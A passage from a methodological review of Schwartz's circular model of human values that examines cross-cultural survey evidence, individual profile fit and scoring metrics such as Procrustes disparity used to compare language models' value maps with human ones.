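The main argument against centering is that a person's average rating may mean something. In the six samples, the average rating correlated at 0.98 or higher with the first principal component, the single score that captures the most differences between people. That component accounted for 27 to 46 percent of the differences, so centering discards a lot of information. Borg and Bardi suggest that people who rate all values highly may be more guided by values in general. In the European sample, the average rating correlated at 0.22 with having a sense of direction in life and at 0.24 with feeling positive about oneself, but at only 0.07 with attending religious services.

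These correlations are hard to interpret because a habit of choosing high answers would raise both the value ratings and the reported well-being. Borg and Bardi's stronger point is that centering changes what a score means. In their data, valuing tradition correlated at −0.10 with self-rated health before centering and at −0.22 after it. A person can have a high centered score for tradition because they rate the other nine values low, so the second correlation partly reflects those values.

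The circle and the average rating are largely separate parts of the same data. Borg and Bardi showed this with unfolding, a relative of MDS that puts people and values on one map, with each person close to the values that person rates highly. The map of raw ratings had to have three dimensions. The values formed a circle that lay almost entirely in one flat plane, and people with lower average ratings were farther from that plane. Borg and Bardi leave open whether researchers should center the ratings. They note that Schwartz recommends raw scores for MDS but corrected scores for predicting behavior.

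### Fitting one map to another

MDS determines the distances between points but not the map's orientation. One program might put power at the top and another at the bottom left, and one map might be the mirror image of the other. Procrustes analysis removes these arbitrary differences by shifting both maps to the same center, rescaling them, and finding the rotation or reflection that brings points with the same label as close together as possible. The remaining mismatch is the sum of the squared distances between matching points. Researchers often express it as a share of the largest possible mismatch, which gives a number from 0 to 1 called the disparity.

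In the worked example, suppose a model's map is also a perfect square, but conservation and self-transcendence are swapped, so openness is opposite self-transcendence instead of conservation. No rotation or reflection can undo the swap, and the best fit leaves a disparity of 0.75.

### What the scores leave out

Researchers who study language models have used several scores, which run in different directions and have different scales:

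- Rozen and colleagues add up the squared differences between the model's map and the human map, so lower is better. Their results range from 0.10 to 0.92.
- Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026), in *Teaching Values to Machines*, subtract the disparity from one, so higher is better. Their results range from 0.71 to 0.88.
- Pellert and colleagues also skip the map and correlate the model's 171 pairs of values directly with the human ones, which gives 0.74.
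- Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, compare directions in a model's internal activations with the theory instead of with human answers. They place 20 values at steps of 18 degrees and correlate the model's similarities with the cosines of those angles, using both ranks and actual sizes. Their best results are about 0.51.

These numbers aren't comparable. Yehudai and colleagues call their scores correlations, but one minus disparity behaves like a squared correlation, so a score of 0.81 corresponds to a correlation of 0.9. In the test by Abootorabi and colleagues, even a model that matched people exactly would score below the maximum, because human answers only approximate an evenly spaced circle.

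The next table applies three of the scores to imaginary models, using the ideal four-value circle as the human pattern. The last column is the same whether one correlates ranks or actual sizes.

| Imaginary model | Correlations | Squared differences without rescaling | One minus disparity | Correlation with the human pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as people | Neighbors 0, opposites −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
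| All values rise and fall together | Neighbors 0.67, opposites 0.33 | 0.71 | 1 | 1 |
| Almost no structure | Neighbors −0.30, opposites −0.40 | Under 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| Two values swapped | 0 or −1, but for the wrong pairs | 4 | 0.25 | −0.5 |

The second model has no negative correlations, yet it gets a perfect score on two of the three measures, because rescaling hides the difference in size between the maps and a correlation between two sets of numbers ignores their overall level. The third model is more worrying because all three of its scores are perfect or nearly perfect, even though its opposite values correlate only slightly lower than its neighboring ones. In a small set of answers, that gap could easily be due to chance. A reader would notice the problem only if the researchers also reported the correlations themselves or the Stress of the map, which is about 0.15 here.

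The last row shows that one minus disparity can't be negative, even when a model's values are systematically in the wrong places. Other scores can distinguish systematic misplacement from a lack of structure. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026), for example, uses scores from −1 to 1, where a negative score can mean that values close together for people are far apart for the model.

A score can also ignore distances and use only the order of the values. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Context-Value-Action Architecture for Value-Driven Large Language Model Agents*, trained a program on records of human behavior to judge whether an action fits a person's values. They then measured how well the order of the values in the program's embeddings matched the circle. Their score is the share of pairs in the right order after the best rotation, and it rose from 0.48 before training to 0.75 after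 it. The test covered only eight of the ten values, because they left out power and security over unstable measurements. The formula allows for rotation but not for mirror images, so a perfect circle of eight values running the other way would score only 0.57.

### How well chance would do

Procrustes analysis always finds some fit, so one minus disparity is above zero even for random maps. The effect is large with four values, because four labels can be arranged around a circle in only three ways, ignoring rotations and reflections. Randomly shuffling the labels of a perfect square gives a perfect match a third of the time and a score of 0.25 otherwise, for an average of 0.5.

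Han, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, found a similar chance level in practice. They compared the directions that represent values inside several models with Schwartz's circle, then repeated the comparison with shuffled labels and with random directions. The table gives 1 minus the disparity for two of the models.

| Model and test | Actual directions | Shuffled labels | Random directions |
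|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, four higher-order values | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ten values | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.23 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, ten values | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

For Qwen, the score of 0.29 with ten values is better evidence than the score of 0.71 with four. Ten values can go around a circle in 181,440 orders, so a good match by luck is much less likely. With ten values, the uncertainty range for the actual directions also lies well above both baselines, but with four it overlaps with the range for random directions.

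The choice of baseline also matters. Shuffling the labels keeps the layout of the map and changes only which value goes where, while random directions replace the whole layout. Llama's ten values score clearly better than shuffled labels, but not clearly better than random directions. Han and colleagues emphasize the comparison with shuffled labels and conclude that the order of the ten values is better than chance, but the comparison with random directions makes Llama's result weak evidence for this.

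A similar control is useful when researchers build the circle into a program. *Beyond Independent Labels* (2026) tests a method for detecting values in text. The method treats neighboring values as compatible and opposing ones as unlikely to appear together. The researchers also ran it with the 19 values in random order around the circle. If the scrambled circle helped just as much, the benefit would come from having some circular structure rather than from Schwartz's order.

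Standard significance tests don't replace this kind of comparison. Abootorabi and colleagues report a probability below one in ten trillion that their best correlation, 0.51, arose by chance, but they calculate it as if their 190 pairs of values were independent observations. The pairs come from only 20 directions, each of which appears in 19 pairs, so one unusual direction can shift 19 of the numbers at once. This doesn't affect the correlation, but it makes the reported probability too small by an unknown amount. Shuffling the 20 labels several thousand times and recalculating the correlation each time would give a better estimate.

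## Surveys across people and countries: how well the circle holds

Researchers usually compare a language model with a single map of human values, which averages the answers of tens of thousands of people. This makes sense only if people in different countries produce roughly the same map. Surveys since the 1990s suggest that they mostly do. The main exceptions are in poorer countries and among values that lie close together on the circle.

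### From 20 countries to 49 groups

Schwartz's first large test was *Universals in the content and structure of values* (1992), which covered 20 countries. He asked what people value, whether a list of values could be complete, whether the values mean the same thing to different groups, and how they are related. He concluded that the values' meaning was "reasonably equivalent across most groups" and that two basic oppositions organize them. By 1994, he had evidence from 97 samples in 44 countries.

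The 2012 study by Schwartz and colleagues was the first test of the 19 narrower values. They gave a forerunner of the PVQ-RR to 6,059 people, about two-thirds of them university students, in 15 samples from 10 countries. In every sample, the items fell into the four higher-order groups, with at most one item out of place. The narrower values also separated fairly well, with at least 17 of the 19 having their own region on the map in 80 percent of the samples.

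Two choices could have made these maps fit the predicted circle better than they should. The researchers started the mapping program from that circle, but a starting layout computed from the data gave very similar results. They also dropped nine of the 57 items before drawing the maps because those items fitted the 19 values poorly. Dropping them is a more serious concern because it removed some of the items most likely to land in the wrong place.

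Most research on models uses Schwartz and Cieciuch's study of 49 cultural groups as its human benchmark. Schwartz gave the PVQ-RR to researchers around the world if they agreed to share their data, which they collected between 2017 and 2020. Most of the samples were convenience samples, meaning people who were easy to recruit. Sample sizes ranged from 226 in Romania to 6,867 in the United States, and average ages from 19 in Costa Rica to 46 in South Africa.

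For the pooled map, Schwartz and Cieciuch weighted all 49 groups equally, so each Romanian counted about 30 times as much as each American. The 19 values appeared in exactly the predicted order. The researchers then fitted each group's own map to the pooled one and compared the two with Tucker's phi, a measure of similarity that they calculated separately for each dimension:

φ = Σxy / √(Σx² · Σy²)

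Here x and y are a value's positions on the two maps, and the sums run over all 19 values. A phi of 1 means the positions are proportional. On the first dimension, which separates values focused on oneself from those focused on others, all 49 groups scored above 0.90, a common threshold for a good match. On the second dimension, 40 did, while Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines scored below 0.85, which researchers usually treat as a mismatch.

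Such results depend heavily on the questionnaire. Schwartz and Cieciuch cite a similar analysis by the psychologist Ronald Fischer, who used the older Schwartz Value Survey with 53 samples of teachers. His average similarity was 0.525, compared with 0.953 for the same ten values in the PVQ-RR.

### The values that moved

In the 2012 study, Schwartz and colleagues expected universalism to lie next to self-direction and benevolence to lie closer to conformity. The positions of universalism and benevolence were reversed in all 15 samples, although in three of them the tolerance part of universalism was still next to self-direction. Many earlier maps from the 40-item portrait questionnaire had shown a similar reversal.

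Schwartz and colleagues had no definitive explanation. They suggested that protecting nature had become a social norm and a response to a perceived threat, which would bring universalism closer to conformity and security. The new benevolence items could also have contributed. They describe actively caring for chosen friends and being someone others can rely on, whereas the older survey included honesty, forgiveness and responsibility, which sound more traditional.

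Two smaller departures were that humility and interpersonal conformity (not upsetting others) had no consistent order, and that tradition often appeared outside the ring instead of between its expected neighbors.

Schwartz later changed the theory to match. The order that he and Cieciuch tested in the 49 groups puts benevolence next to self-direction. The perfect match is therefore good evidence that the pattern recurs in new samples, but it doesn't confirm the order he first predicted. Researchers who score language models against the circle can also be misled, because the 1992 version and the 49-group map of 19 values put benevolence in different places.

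The circle on the pooled map is also uneven. Values in the same higher-order group lie closer together, and societal security lies nearer the center than the other values. Schwartz and Cieciuch found that societal security correlated more positively with universalism than they expected, perhaps because both involve concern for the wider society.

### The ranking most societies share

People in different societies also agree surprisingly well on which values matter most. Schwartz and Bardi (2001) described this agreement for the ten original values in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, and the 49-group study found a similar ranking for the 19 narrower ones. The table gives centered scores, so 0 is a respondent's average rating across all items. The last column shows the range for the middle half of the groups.

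| Value | Median group | Middle half of groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benevolence–caring | 0.79 | 0.56 to 0.89 |
| Benevolence–dependability | 0.73 | 0.55 to 0.91 |
| Self-direction–action | 0.60 | 0.47 to 0.73 |
| Self-direction–thought | 0.58 | 0.39 to 0.70 |
| Universalism–concern | 0.50 | 0.38 to 0.67 |
| Universalism–tolerance | 0.37 | 0.18 to 0.51 |
| Security–societal | 0.32 | 0.13 to 0.44 |
| Security–personal | 0.28 | 0.22 to 0.37 |
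| Hedonism | 0.23 | 0.09 to 0.48 |
| Achievement | 0.08 | −0.05 to 0.28 |
| Face | 0.05 | −0.11 to 0.20 |
| Universalism–nature | −0.11 | −0.24 to 0.09 |
| Stimulation | −0.11 | −0.29 to 0.01 |
| Conformity–interpersonal | −0.16 | −0.34 to 0.04 |
| Humility | −0.21 | −0.33 to −0.10 |
| Conformity–rules | −0.26 | −0.46 to −0.12 |
| Tradition | −0.72 | −0.94 to −0.33 |
| Power–resources | −1.33 | −1.59 to −0.99 |
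| Power–dominance | −1.40 | −1.56 to −1.11 |

A value's ranking is separate from its position on the circle. Stimulation and interpersonal conformity have almost the same score but are on opposing sides. Achievement and dominance are neighbors, yet their scores differ by about 1.5 points.

Schwartz and Bardi recommend using the shared ranking as a baseline when interpreting a particular group's priorities, and they illustrate this with Singapore and the United States. Most countries put benevolence near the top, so its high rank in one country reveals little about that country. The same applies to a language model that ranks benevolence first and power last.

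### A weaker second dimension in poorer countries

The strongest challenge to a universal circle concerns the diagonal that runs from "growth" values, such as self-direction and universalism, to "protection" values, such as security and power. The other diagonal separates personal values, such as achievement and stimulation, from social ones, such as benevolence and tradition. If people in a population differed only along this second diagonal, their circle would collapse into a line.

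Strack and Dobewall (2012), in *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries*, measured how close some countries come to this. They analyzed 98 samples from 33 countries, collected between 2002 and 2008 with the European Social Survey's 21-item questionnaire. For each sample, they estimated how much of the variation in answers came from each diagonal and how much from a general habit of giving high or low ratings.

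| Source of variation | Lowest sample | Highest sample |
|---|---|---|
| General rating habit | 12% | 32% |
| Personal versus social values | 10% | 29% |
| Growth versus protection values | 2% | 22% |

The growth versus protection dimension explained the most variation in Austria in 2002 and the least in Turkey in 2008. It explained under 5 percent in nine samples from Hungary, Romania, Slovakia, Turkey and Ukraine. Each of the 21 items accounts for 4.8 percent of the total variation, so by a common rule of thumb a dimension this weak isn't worth counting. Strack and Dobewall also built a development index from national income, insecure employment, women's seats in parliament, broadband use and the number of researchers. Among countries surveyed in the same round, the index correlated at 0.76 with the strength of the growth versus protection dimension.

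Rating habits explain part of this. The growth–protection dimension was weaker where more people gave similar ratings to everything, which leaves less variation for any dimension to explain. But the personal–social dimension was not weaker in those samples, so rating habits can't be the whole explanation. Strack and Dobewall also fixed each item's position on the diagonals to its average position across Europe, so if people in Turkey disagreed mainly about a somewhat different mix of protective values, their growth–protection figure would be low even though their values had a second dimension.

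Other researchers found a similar pattern with other methods. According to Strack and Dobewall, a 2008 study of 38 countries by Johnny Fontaine, Schwartz and others found correlations between growth and protection values from −0.7 to −0.2, with the weaker ones in less developed countries. Fontaine and his colleagues had centered the ratings, which by itself lowers correlations, so −0.2 may not reflect any real conflict. In a 2012 analysis of 318 studies, Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle sorted countries into eight clusters and found that values in two of them had an almost one-dimensional structure.

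Schwartz accepts the pattern but describes it more mildly. In a 2011 study of the European Social Survey, he and two colleagues wrote that the circle "fits somewhat less well in less developed societies", although the strength of the conflict between growth and protection correlated at about 0.85 with development. Schwartz attributes this to the greater freedom that development gives people to choose goals of growth and self-expression. Where few people have that freedom, people may rarely have to choose between growth and safety. Across the 49 groups, the Human Development Index, which combines income, education and life expectancy, correlated at 0.48 with how well the second dimension matched the pooled map.

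It is quite possible that values in Romania, Slovakia, Ukraine and Turkey have the usual order around the circle but a much weaker conflict between growth and protection. That would reconcile the 49-group study with Strack and Dobewall. In the 49-group study, Romania, Slovakia and Ukraine scored above 0.90 on both dimensions, and Turkey did so on the first. But the score, Tucker's phi, ignores the length of a dimension. If every value's position on the second dimension shrinks to a fifth, the circle becomes a narrow ellipse and phi is still 1. The two studies also used different questionnaires, and the average ages in the later study's samples from these four countries were between 22 and 25.

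The evidence therefore supports a universal opposition between personal and social values more strongly than a universal circle. How well the circle holds also seems to vary gradually with development, so dividing countries into those with a circle and those without one would be misleading.

### Neighbors that blur together

Factor analysis tests whether groups of items measure separate underlying values. In the 21-item questionnaire, it typically finds only seven values instead of ten, because some neighboring values overlap too much. Schwartz replies that neighbors on a continuum should overlap, especially since he deliberately chose varied items for each broad value.

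The narrower values were partly a response to this problem, and they helped. In the 2012 study, no two of the 19 values correlated above 0.80 after the researchers allowed for measurement error. But the self-enhancement model, which separated achievement, dominance and control of resources, met all the standards for a good fit in only 22 of the 49 groups. Schwartz and Cieciuch made it fit in every group by adjusting it separately for each, but this is weak support for the model because they chose the adjustments after seeing where it failed.

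The model tended to fit worse in less developed societies. Schwartz and Cieciuch suggest that where resources are scarce, people have less reason to distinguish between kinds of self-interest. Some items, such as having ambitions and being successful, also had nearly the same meaning, which could produce poor fit even without cultural differences.

### When the same answer means different things

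Comparing groups requires measurement invariance, which means that a question measures the same thing in the same way in every group. A simple model of an answer is:

answer = τ + λ · value + error

The slope λ is how much the answer rises as a person holds the value more strongly. The starting point τ is the predicted answer when the value is at zero. Suppose "Obeying all the laws is important to her" sounds stricter in one language than in another. People who care equally about rules might then answer half a point lower in the stricter-sounding language. This lowers τ for that language, so comparing averages between countries is misleading, but correlations within each country are unaffected.

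Cieciuch, Davidov and colleagues (2014), in *Comparing results of an exact vs. an approximate (Bayesian) measurement invariance test*, distinguish three levels:

- *Configural invariance* means that the same items measure the same values in every group.
- *Metric invariance* means that the slopes are also equal, which allows researchers to compare how values relate to other things.
- *Scalar invariance* means that the starting points are equal too, which researchers need in order to compare averages.

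Researchers test for these levels by forcing the slopes or starting points to be equal across groups and checking how much worse the model fits. For self-transcendence in the 49 groups, one index of fit, on which 1 is perfect, was 0.953 at first. It fell to 0.947 with equal slopes and to 0.877 with equal starting points as well. The usual limit is a drop of 0.01 per step, so only the first step passed. Openness to change and conservation had similar results, and self-enhancement came close to metric invariance only after further adjustments. No higher-order value reached scalar invariance.

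The 49-group data are better suited to comparing correlations than averages, so Schwartz and Cieciuch warn against treating their table of average scores as norms. They also tested each higher-order value separately, because putting opposing values in the same model would have disturbed it. Their results therefore don't show that values on opposite sides of the circle conflict equally strongly in all 49 groups.

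Scalar invariance may be too strict a standard. In data from 3,011 people in eight countries, an exact test supported it for 10 of the 19 values. When Cieciuch and colleagues reanalyzed the data with a method that allows tiny differences between countries, all 19 values passed. A more lenient test will pass more values, but the researchers cite simulations in which differences this small did not bias the conclusions. Still, all eight countries were fairly wealthy, and six were European.

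### Recent tests in China and the Netherlands

In *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025) gave the PVQ-RR to 9,590 people aged 11 to 60, more than half of them under 18. As the theory predicts, openness to change was opposite conservation, and self-enhancement was opposite self-transcendence. But some individual values were far from their usual places. Dependability was between conservation and self-enhancement, on the other side of the map from caring, and both kinds of security were near universalism.

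Wang and colleagues attribute these shifts to Chinese culture. They argue that people see trustworthiness as both a duty and a condition for success, and personal safety as part of the safety of the group. The explanation for security fits the 49-group map, where there was a hint that societal security has something in common with universalism. The explanation for dependability is weaker because its three items were not very consistent with each other (Cronbach's alpha 0.55), and an unreliable score can be misplaced on the map for reasons unrelated to culture.

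The ranking differed too, with societal security first overall. Dominance and control of resources came last in every age group, as they do elsewhere. Wang and colleagues mention patriotism and the pandemic as possible reasons for the difference. Another possible reason is that the younger participants filled in the questionnaire in class under their teachers' supervision, which may have encouraged socially approved answers. In an earlier Chinese study, which used an older version of the questionnaire, obedience to rules came first and societal security fourth.

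The map for the oldest group, aged 51 to 60, matched the overall Chinese map poorly, with phi values of 0.78 and 0.48. The researchers suggest that growing up around the Cultural Revolution may have shaped this generation's values, but the group had only 91 members, so its map is unreliable. The comparison also favors younger people because their answers largely determined the overall map.

Smallenbroek and colleagues tested whether the circle appears in answers to a questionnaire written before the circle was proposed. They used Rokeach's items from a large Dutch panel, in which people rate the items instead of ranking them. They could measure eight of Schwartz's ten values, since no items were suitable for power or tradition. The eight appeared in the predicted order, and the map of these values was very similar to one from the Dutch part of the European Social Survey, with a congruence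 of 0.97.

This evidence is less independent than it seems, because the researchers chose and classified some items by where they fell on earlier maps. For example, they expected "freedom" to belong to self-direction, but it appeared among the universalism items in all ten subsamples, so they reclassified it. Their program also started from the predicted order and forced the final items onto a circle.

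The correlations with political views are more convincing, since the researchers didn't use them to choose items. People who valued universalism, benevolence and self-direction more were somewhat more left-wing, and those who valued conformity more were somewhat more right-wing. These correlations were modest, with absolute values of 0.22 or less. Some expected relationships didn't appear, such as a correlation between conformity and the personality trait of agreeableness.

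### Which humans to compare a model with

A model's map should not have to match the pooled human map better than the maps of individual human groups do. Schwartz and Cieciuch have published the coordinates of all 49 maps, so researchers can calculate the same score for each group and see where the model falls among them. A model that scores about as well as the Philippines is unusual by human standards but still within the human range. The reliability of individual values should also be compared with the human results. The humility items reached an alpha of 0.60 in only 4 of the 49 groups, so a low alpha for humility is not evidence that a model is unlike people.

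One minus disparity can be high even when a model's circle of values is flattened. Suppose the values are in the right order but form an ellipse half as wide as it is long. If the values are evenly spaced on the human circle, the score is (1 + c)² / (2(1 + c²)), where c is the ratio of the ellipse's width to its length. The score is 0.9 when c = 0.5, and it is still 0.5 when the second dimension disappears completely. Researchers who report only this number could miss the difference that separates richer from poorer countries in the European data, so they should also report the strength of each dimension.

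Comparisons of average scores are less reliable. If a model rates caring half a point higher than people do, the difference may reflect its values or only its response to the wording. Researchers have not established scalar invariance across the 49 human groups, so they can't assume it between people and a model. The language of the questionnaire and the age of the personas also affect the comparison. A model that puts societal security first when answering in Chinese differs from the pooled ranking but agrees with the largest recent Chinese sample.

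A population's average can also fail to describe any of its members. If half the people prize excitement and the other half prize tradition, the average suggests moderate concern for both. In *A New Empirical Approach to Intercultural Comparisons of Value Preferences*, Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) therefore compare each person's ranking with ten ideal rankings, one for each value. The ideal ranking for stimulation, for example, puts stimulation first, its neighbors next and the opposing values last. They assign each person to the closest ideal ranking if the correlation is at least 0.5, then count the people in each type. Researchers could do the same with a model's personas, and might find almost no traditionalists or thrill-seekers among them even when their average matches the human one.

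## Evidence within a single person: profiles, memory, change and behavior

Researchers find Schwartz's circle by correlating values across people, but whether one persona is coherent is a question about a single respondent. Suppose Anna rates tradition 5 and stimulation 2, while Ben rates them 2 and 5, so the two values are opposed across people. If each of them also rates both values half a point higher in good months than in bad ones, the values rise and fall together within each person.

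*Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) distinguishes four value structures by separating differences between people from differences within one person, and lasting priorities ("value traits") from what someone finds important at the moment ("value states"). One person's answers to a single questionnaire can't show how values correlate, so researchers either check whether the person's ratings have the shape that the circle predicts or measure the same people repeatedly to see which values change together.

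### People and values on one map

In the unfolding model, which goes back to the psychologist Clyde Coombs, people should rate a value higher the closer it is to their own point on the map. *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches* (Borg, Dobewall and Aavik, 2016) uses this idea to explain the circle as the result of each person looking for a compromise position among values that are partly similar and partly incompatible.

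To fit the model, a researcher first turns each rating into a dissimilarity, δ, by subtracting it from the top of the scale. A rating of 6 out of 6 becomes 0, and a rating of 2 becomes 4. The program then moves all the points to make this sum as small as possible:

Σ(d − b·δ)²

Here d is the distance on the map between a person and a value, b is a scaling factor, and the sum runs over every combination of person and value.

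Take the four higher-order values, evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and let ratings drop by two points per unit of distance. The model then predicts these ratings:

| Person's position | Openness to change | Self-transcendence | Conservation | Self-enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway from the center to openness | 5 | 3.8 | 3 | 3.8 |
| In the center | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

No position gives a 6 to both openness and conservation. Those two points are 2 apart, so a person's distances to them add up to at least 2, and the two ratings add up to at most 8. This claim about individuals is stronger than the claim about correlations because, as Borg and Bardi note, the usual map of correlations follows from unfolding but does not imply it.

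Ingwer Borg, Anat Bardi and Schwartz tested the model on 2,883 people in five samples from Britain, the United States and Iran. In each sample's map, the values formed a circle in roughly the predicted order, with people scattered inside it. The maps represented most individuals well.

As with MDS, a round map can be an artifact. Borg and Bardi warn that if researchers calculate dissimilarities by subtracting the ratings from too large a number, everyone seems about equally far from every value. The program then draws the values in a circle with all the people bunched in the middle, whatever they answered. The five-sample test used centered ratings, which push the result toward this pattern. Suppose a person averages 4 and rates two values 6 and 2, which become 2 and −2 after centering. Subtracting from 6 gives dissimilarities of 0 and 4 for the raw ratings but 4 and 8 for the centered ones,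 which are proportionally much closer.

Borg and Bardi's later analysis of the raw ratings makes this less of a worry. In the sample they examined most closely, 69 students in Britain, the positions of the values based on raw ratings correlated at 0.96 with those based on centered ratings. The higher-order values were also opposed as predicted in all the samples.

### How well individual profiles fit

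The psychologists Gollan and Witte tested individual profiles more directly in 2014. They compared each person's ratings with ten ideal profiles and counted the fit as poor if the highest correlation was below 0.50. Witte and colleagues later used a similar method to sort people into types. *Examining the consistency and coherence of values in young children* (Collins, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives the numbers in each ideal profile: 1 for the value itself, 0.81 for its two neighbors, 0.31 for the next two, and so on down to −1 for the opposite value.

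The adults in Gollan and Witte's study averaged 0.61. But keeping the best of ten correlations raises everyone's score, and Collins and colleagues cite a chance average of 0.49 from Borg, Bardi and Schwartz. So the average adult fits the circle better than chance, but a cutoff of 0.50 accepts many profiles that fit no better than random ones.

Borg and Bardi prefer unfolding partly because it doesn't assume that values form a circle. Gollan and Witte's method only measures how closely a person fits a predefined circle, whereas an unfolding map could have some other shape. But some people can fit a map badly even when it fits the whole sample well, so individual scores are still useful.

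An earlier attempt to place individuals on the circle had a similar problem with chance. Huismans and van Schuur (2010), in *Taking Advantage of the Circular Structure of Human Values*, gave Dutch students a 1 for each value they rated at or above the sample's average and a 0 for each of the others. They looked for the longest unbroken run of zeros around the circle and placed the student in the middle of the remaining values. If two runs tied for longest, they tried the longest run of ones instead. They could place 92 percent of the students, but the same rules assign a position to about 90 percent of the 1,024 possible profiles of ten zeros and ones, so random profiles would have been placed almost as often. Better evidence is that a student's position accounted for 18 percent of the differences in how religious the students were. Religiosity was highest near tradition and lowest near hedonism.

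Collins and colleagues applied Gollan and Witte's method to 329 Australian children aged 5 to 12. The children watched 21 sets of five short animations, each showing a value in action, and picked the ones most and least like them in each set. Each value appeared in five sets. Among five-year-olds, 40 percent chose the same value as most like them at least four of the five times it appeared. A child choosing at random would do this about 13 percent of the time. However, the five-year-olds' average fit to the circle was only 0.52, close to the chance level, compared with 0.64 for twelve-year-olds. Each of these two age groups had only 30 children, but the contrast still suggests that a respondent can have steady favorites without having a circular profile.

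The largest study of individual fit, *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* (Daniel, Bardi and colleagues, 2024), also covers young people. It followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from Australia, Israel, Italy, Poland, Portugal and Switzerland. The researchers drew one unfolding map that let the values move freely and another that fixed them in Schwartz's positions. For comparison, they repeated both after shuffling each child's ratings among the ten values. The table gives the Stress of the maps for four of the samples. Lower Stress means a better fit.

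| Sample | Free map | Free map, shuffled ratings | Fixed circle | Fixed circle, shuffled ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polish adolescents | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| Italian older children | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Swiss younger children | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
| Polish younger children | 0.14 | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |

The fixed circle beats shuffled ratings by only a little, and among the younger Polish children it doesn't beat them at all. The free maps do much better, but part of their advantage probably comes from the value ranking that most people share. If nearly all children rate power low, a free map can move power away from everyone, which a fixed circle can't do. This happened in several samples. A persona could therefore fit the human map quite well just by ranking values as most people do.

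### A profile that breaks the circle

Imagine a rescue helicopter pilot who rates every value exactly as highly as its opposite:

| Opposing values | Her rating of each |
|---|---|
| Stimulation and conformity | 6 |
| Achievement and benevolence | 5 |
| Self-direction and security | 4 |
| Power and universalism | 3 |
| Hedonism and tradition | 2 |

Her profile correlates at exactly 0 with all ten ideal profiles, because the contributions of opposite values cancel out. An unfolding map with evenly spaced values would put her in the center and predict a rating of 4 for every value, which is two points too low for stimulation and conformity.

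Her ratings are still rational. They put her values in a clear order with no contradictions, and her job serves both of her top values, since she flies into storms and follows every checklist. She would have a problem only if she often had to choose between excitement and rules and had no way to decide. Her profile is unusual because most people don't benefit from this combination in their own lives.

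People who rate opposing values highly may not be rare. The German sociologist Helmut Klages described "active realists", who care strongly about both duty and self-realization, and surveys often find them to be the most common type. A critic objected that competent citizens should be able to set clear priorities among conflicting values. In *Do the PVQ and the IRVS scales for personal values*, Borg, Hermann and colleagues (2019) reconcile this type with the circle by noting that the theory concerns ratings relative to a person's own average. Someone who rates everything highly has nearly equal centered scores, so this "value generalist" belongs in the center of the map and fits it well. The pilot is also in the center but fits badly, so a researcher who reports only positions would confuse the two.

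It is unclear whether a misfit like hers causes trouble. Daniel and colleagues cite research in which people who gave similar importance to very different values tended to feel more conflict. But they say that no evidence yet links the fit of a person's value structure to well-being, and suggest that the effects might differ in cultures that are more accepting of contradiction.

Daniel and colleagues found that children who fitted their sample's free map worse at the start changed their values more later on, with average correlations between 0.29 and 0.40 depending on how change was measured. For misfit with the fixed circle, the correlations were between 0.15 and 0.20. They suggest that incoherence may push people to revise their values. A simpler explanation is that some children answered carelessly the first time. Careless answers fit any map badly and differ a lot from the answers the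 same child gives later. The researchers can't separate these explanations, because they measured misfit without changing it.

### Links in memory

Ali Pakizeh, Jochen Gebauer and Gregory Maio (2007) tested for the circle by measuring how quickly people judge values. If two values are connected in someone's mind, because they serve the same motive or because they conflict, thinking about one should affect how fast the person judges the other. Daniel and colleagues count these reaction times as evidence for the circle. The reaction times are useful because a habit of giving high ratings can't easily produce them.

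But values can be linked in memory without being linked as priorities. A person who cares about neither freedom nor obedience still knows that the two often clash, and may judge them quickly for that reason. Reaction times are therefore better evidence of how people understand values than of why they care more or less about a value.

### Values that change together

Averages can't show whether a person who comes to value conformity more also comes to value self-direction less. One study of business students found that, on average, self-enhancement rose during their degree while benevolence fell, but the students whose self-enhancement rose may not have been the ones whose benevolence fell.

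*The Structure of Intra-Individual Value Change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) gives a reason to expect opposing values to change in opposite directions within a person. Suppose an employee has recently come to value both conformity and self-direction more. Whenever a boss asks for something objectionable, the employee feels torn between complying and refusing. One such episode may not matter, but many of them give the employee a reason to give up one of the values.

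To test this, they subtracted each person's earlier score on every value from the later score, then mapped which changes went together. The table covers three of their four studies. The last two columns compare the Stress of a free map with the Stress of one that forces the higher-order values into their predicted regions.

| Sample | Time between surveys | Changes out of place | Free map | Predicted regions |
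|---|---|---|---|---|
| 811 school students in and around Germany | 9 months | Power and achievement swapped; universalism and benevolence swapped | 0.068 | 0.074 |
| 129 students at the University of Kent | About a year | Universalism and benevolence swapped; achievement near the middle | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| 119 students at the University of Kent | 3 months | Universalism and benevolence swapped; stimulation near tradition and conformity | 0.15 | 0.23 |

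In the first two samples, forcing the changes into the predicted regions barely worsened the fit. In the third it worsened the fit considerably, and changes in stimulation correlated at −0.26 with changes in hedonism, even though the two are neighbors on the circle. The swap of universalism and benevolence matters less, since later surveys in many countries found the same swap. The general pattern also appeared in the fourth study, among adults who were not all going through the same life change. People who had experienced more life-changing events changed their values more, and age made little difference once the analysis accounted for those events.

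Bardi and colleagues centered the ratings, but centering doesn't determine which values fall when others rise, so the predicted order is evidence that changes follow the circle. It's weaker evidence that one change causes another. A new parent might value security more because a baby needs protecting, and stimulation less because there is no time for adventures, with neither change affecting the other. A temporary mood could also produce this pattern. A student who felt adventurous on the day of the second survey might have rated stimulation and self-direction higher and security lower, then gone back to normal a week later.

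### Changing one value on purpose

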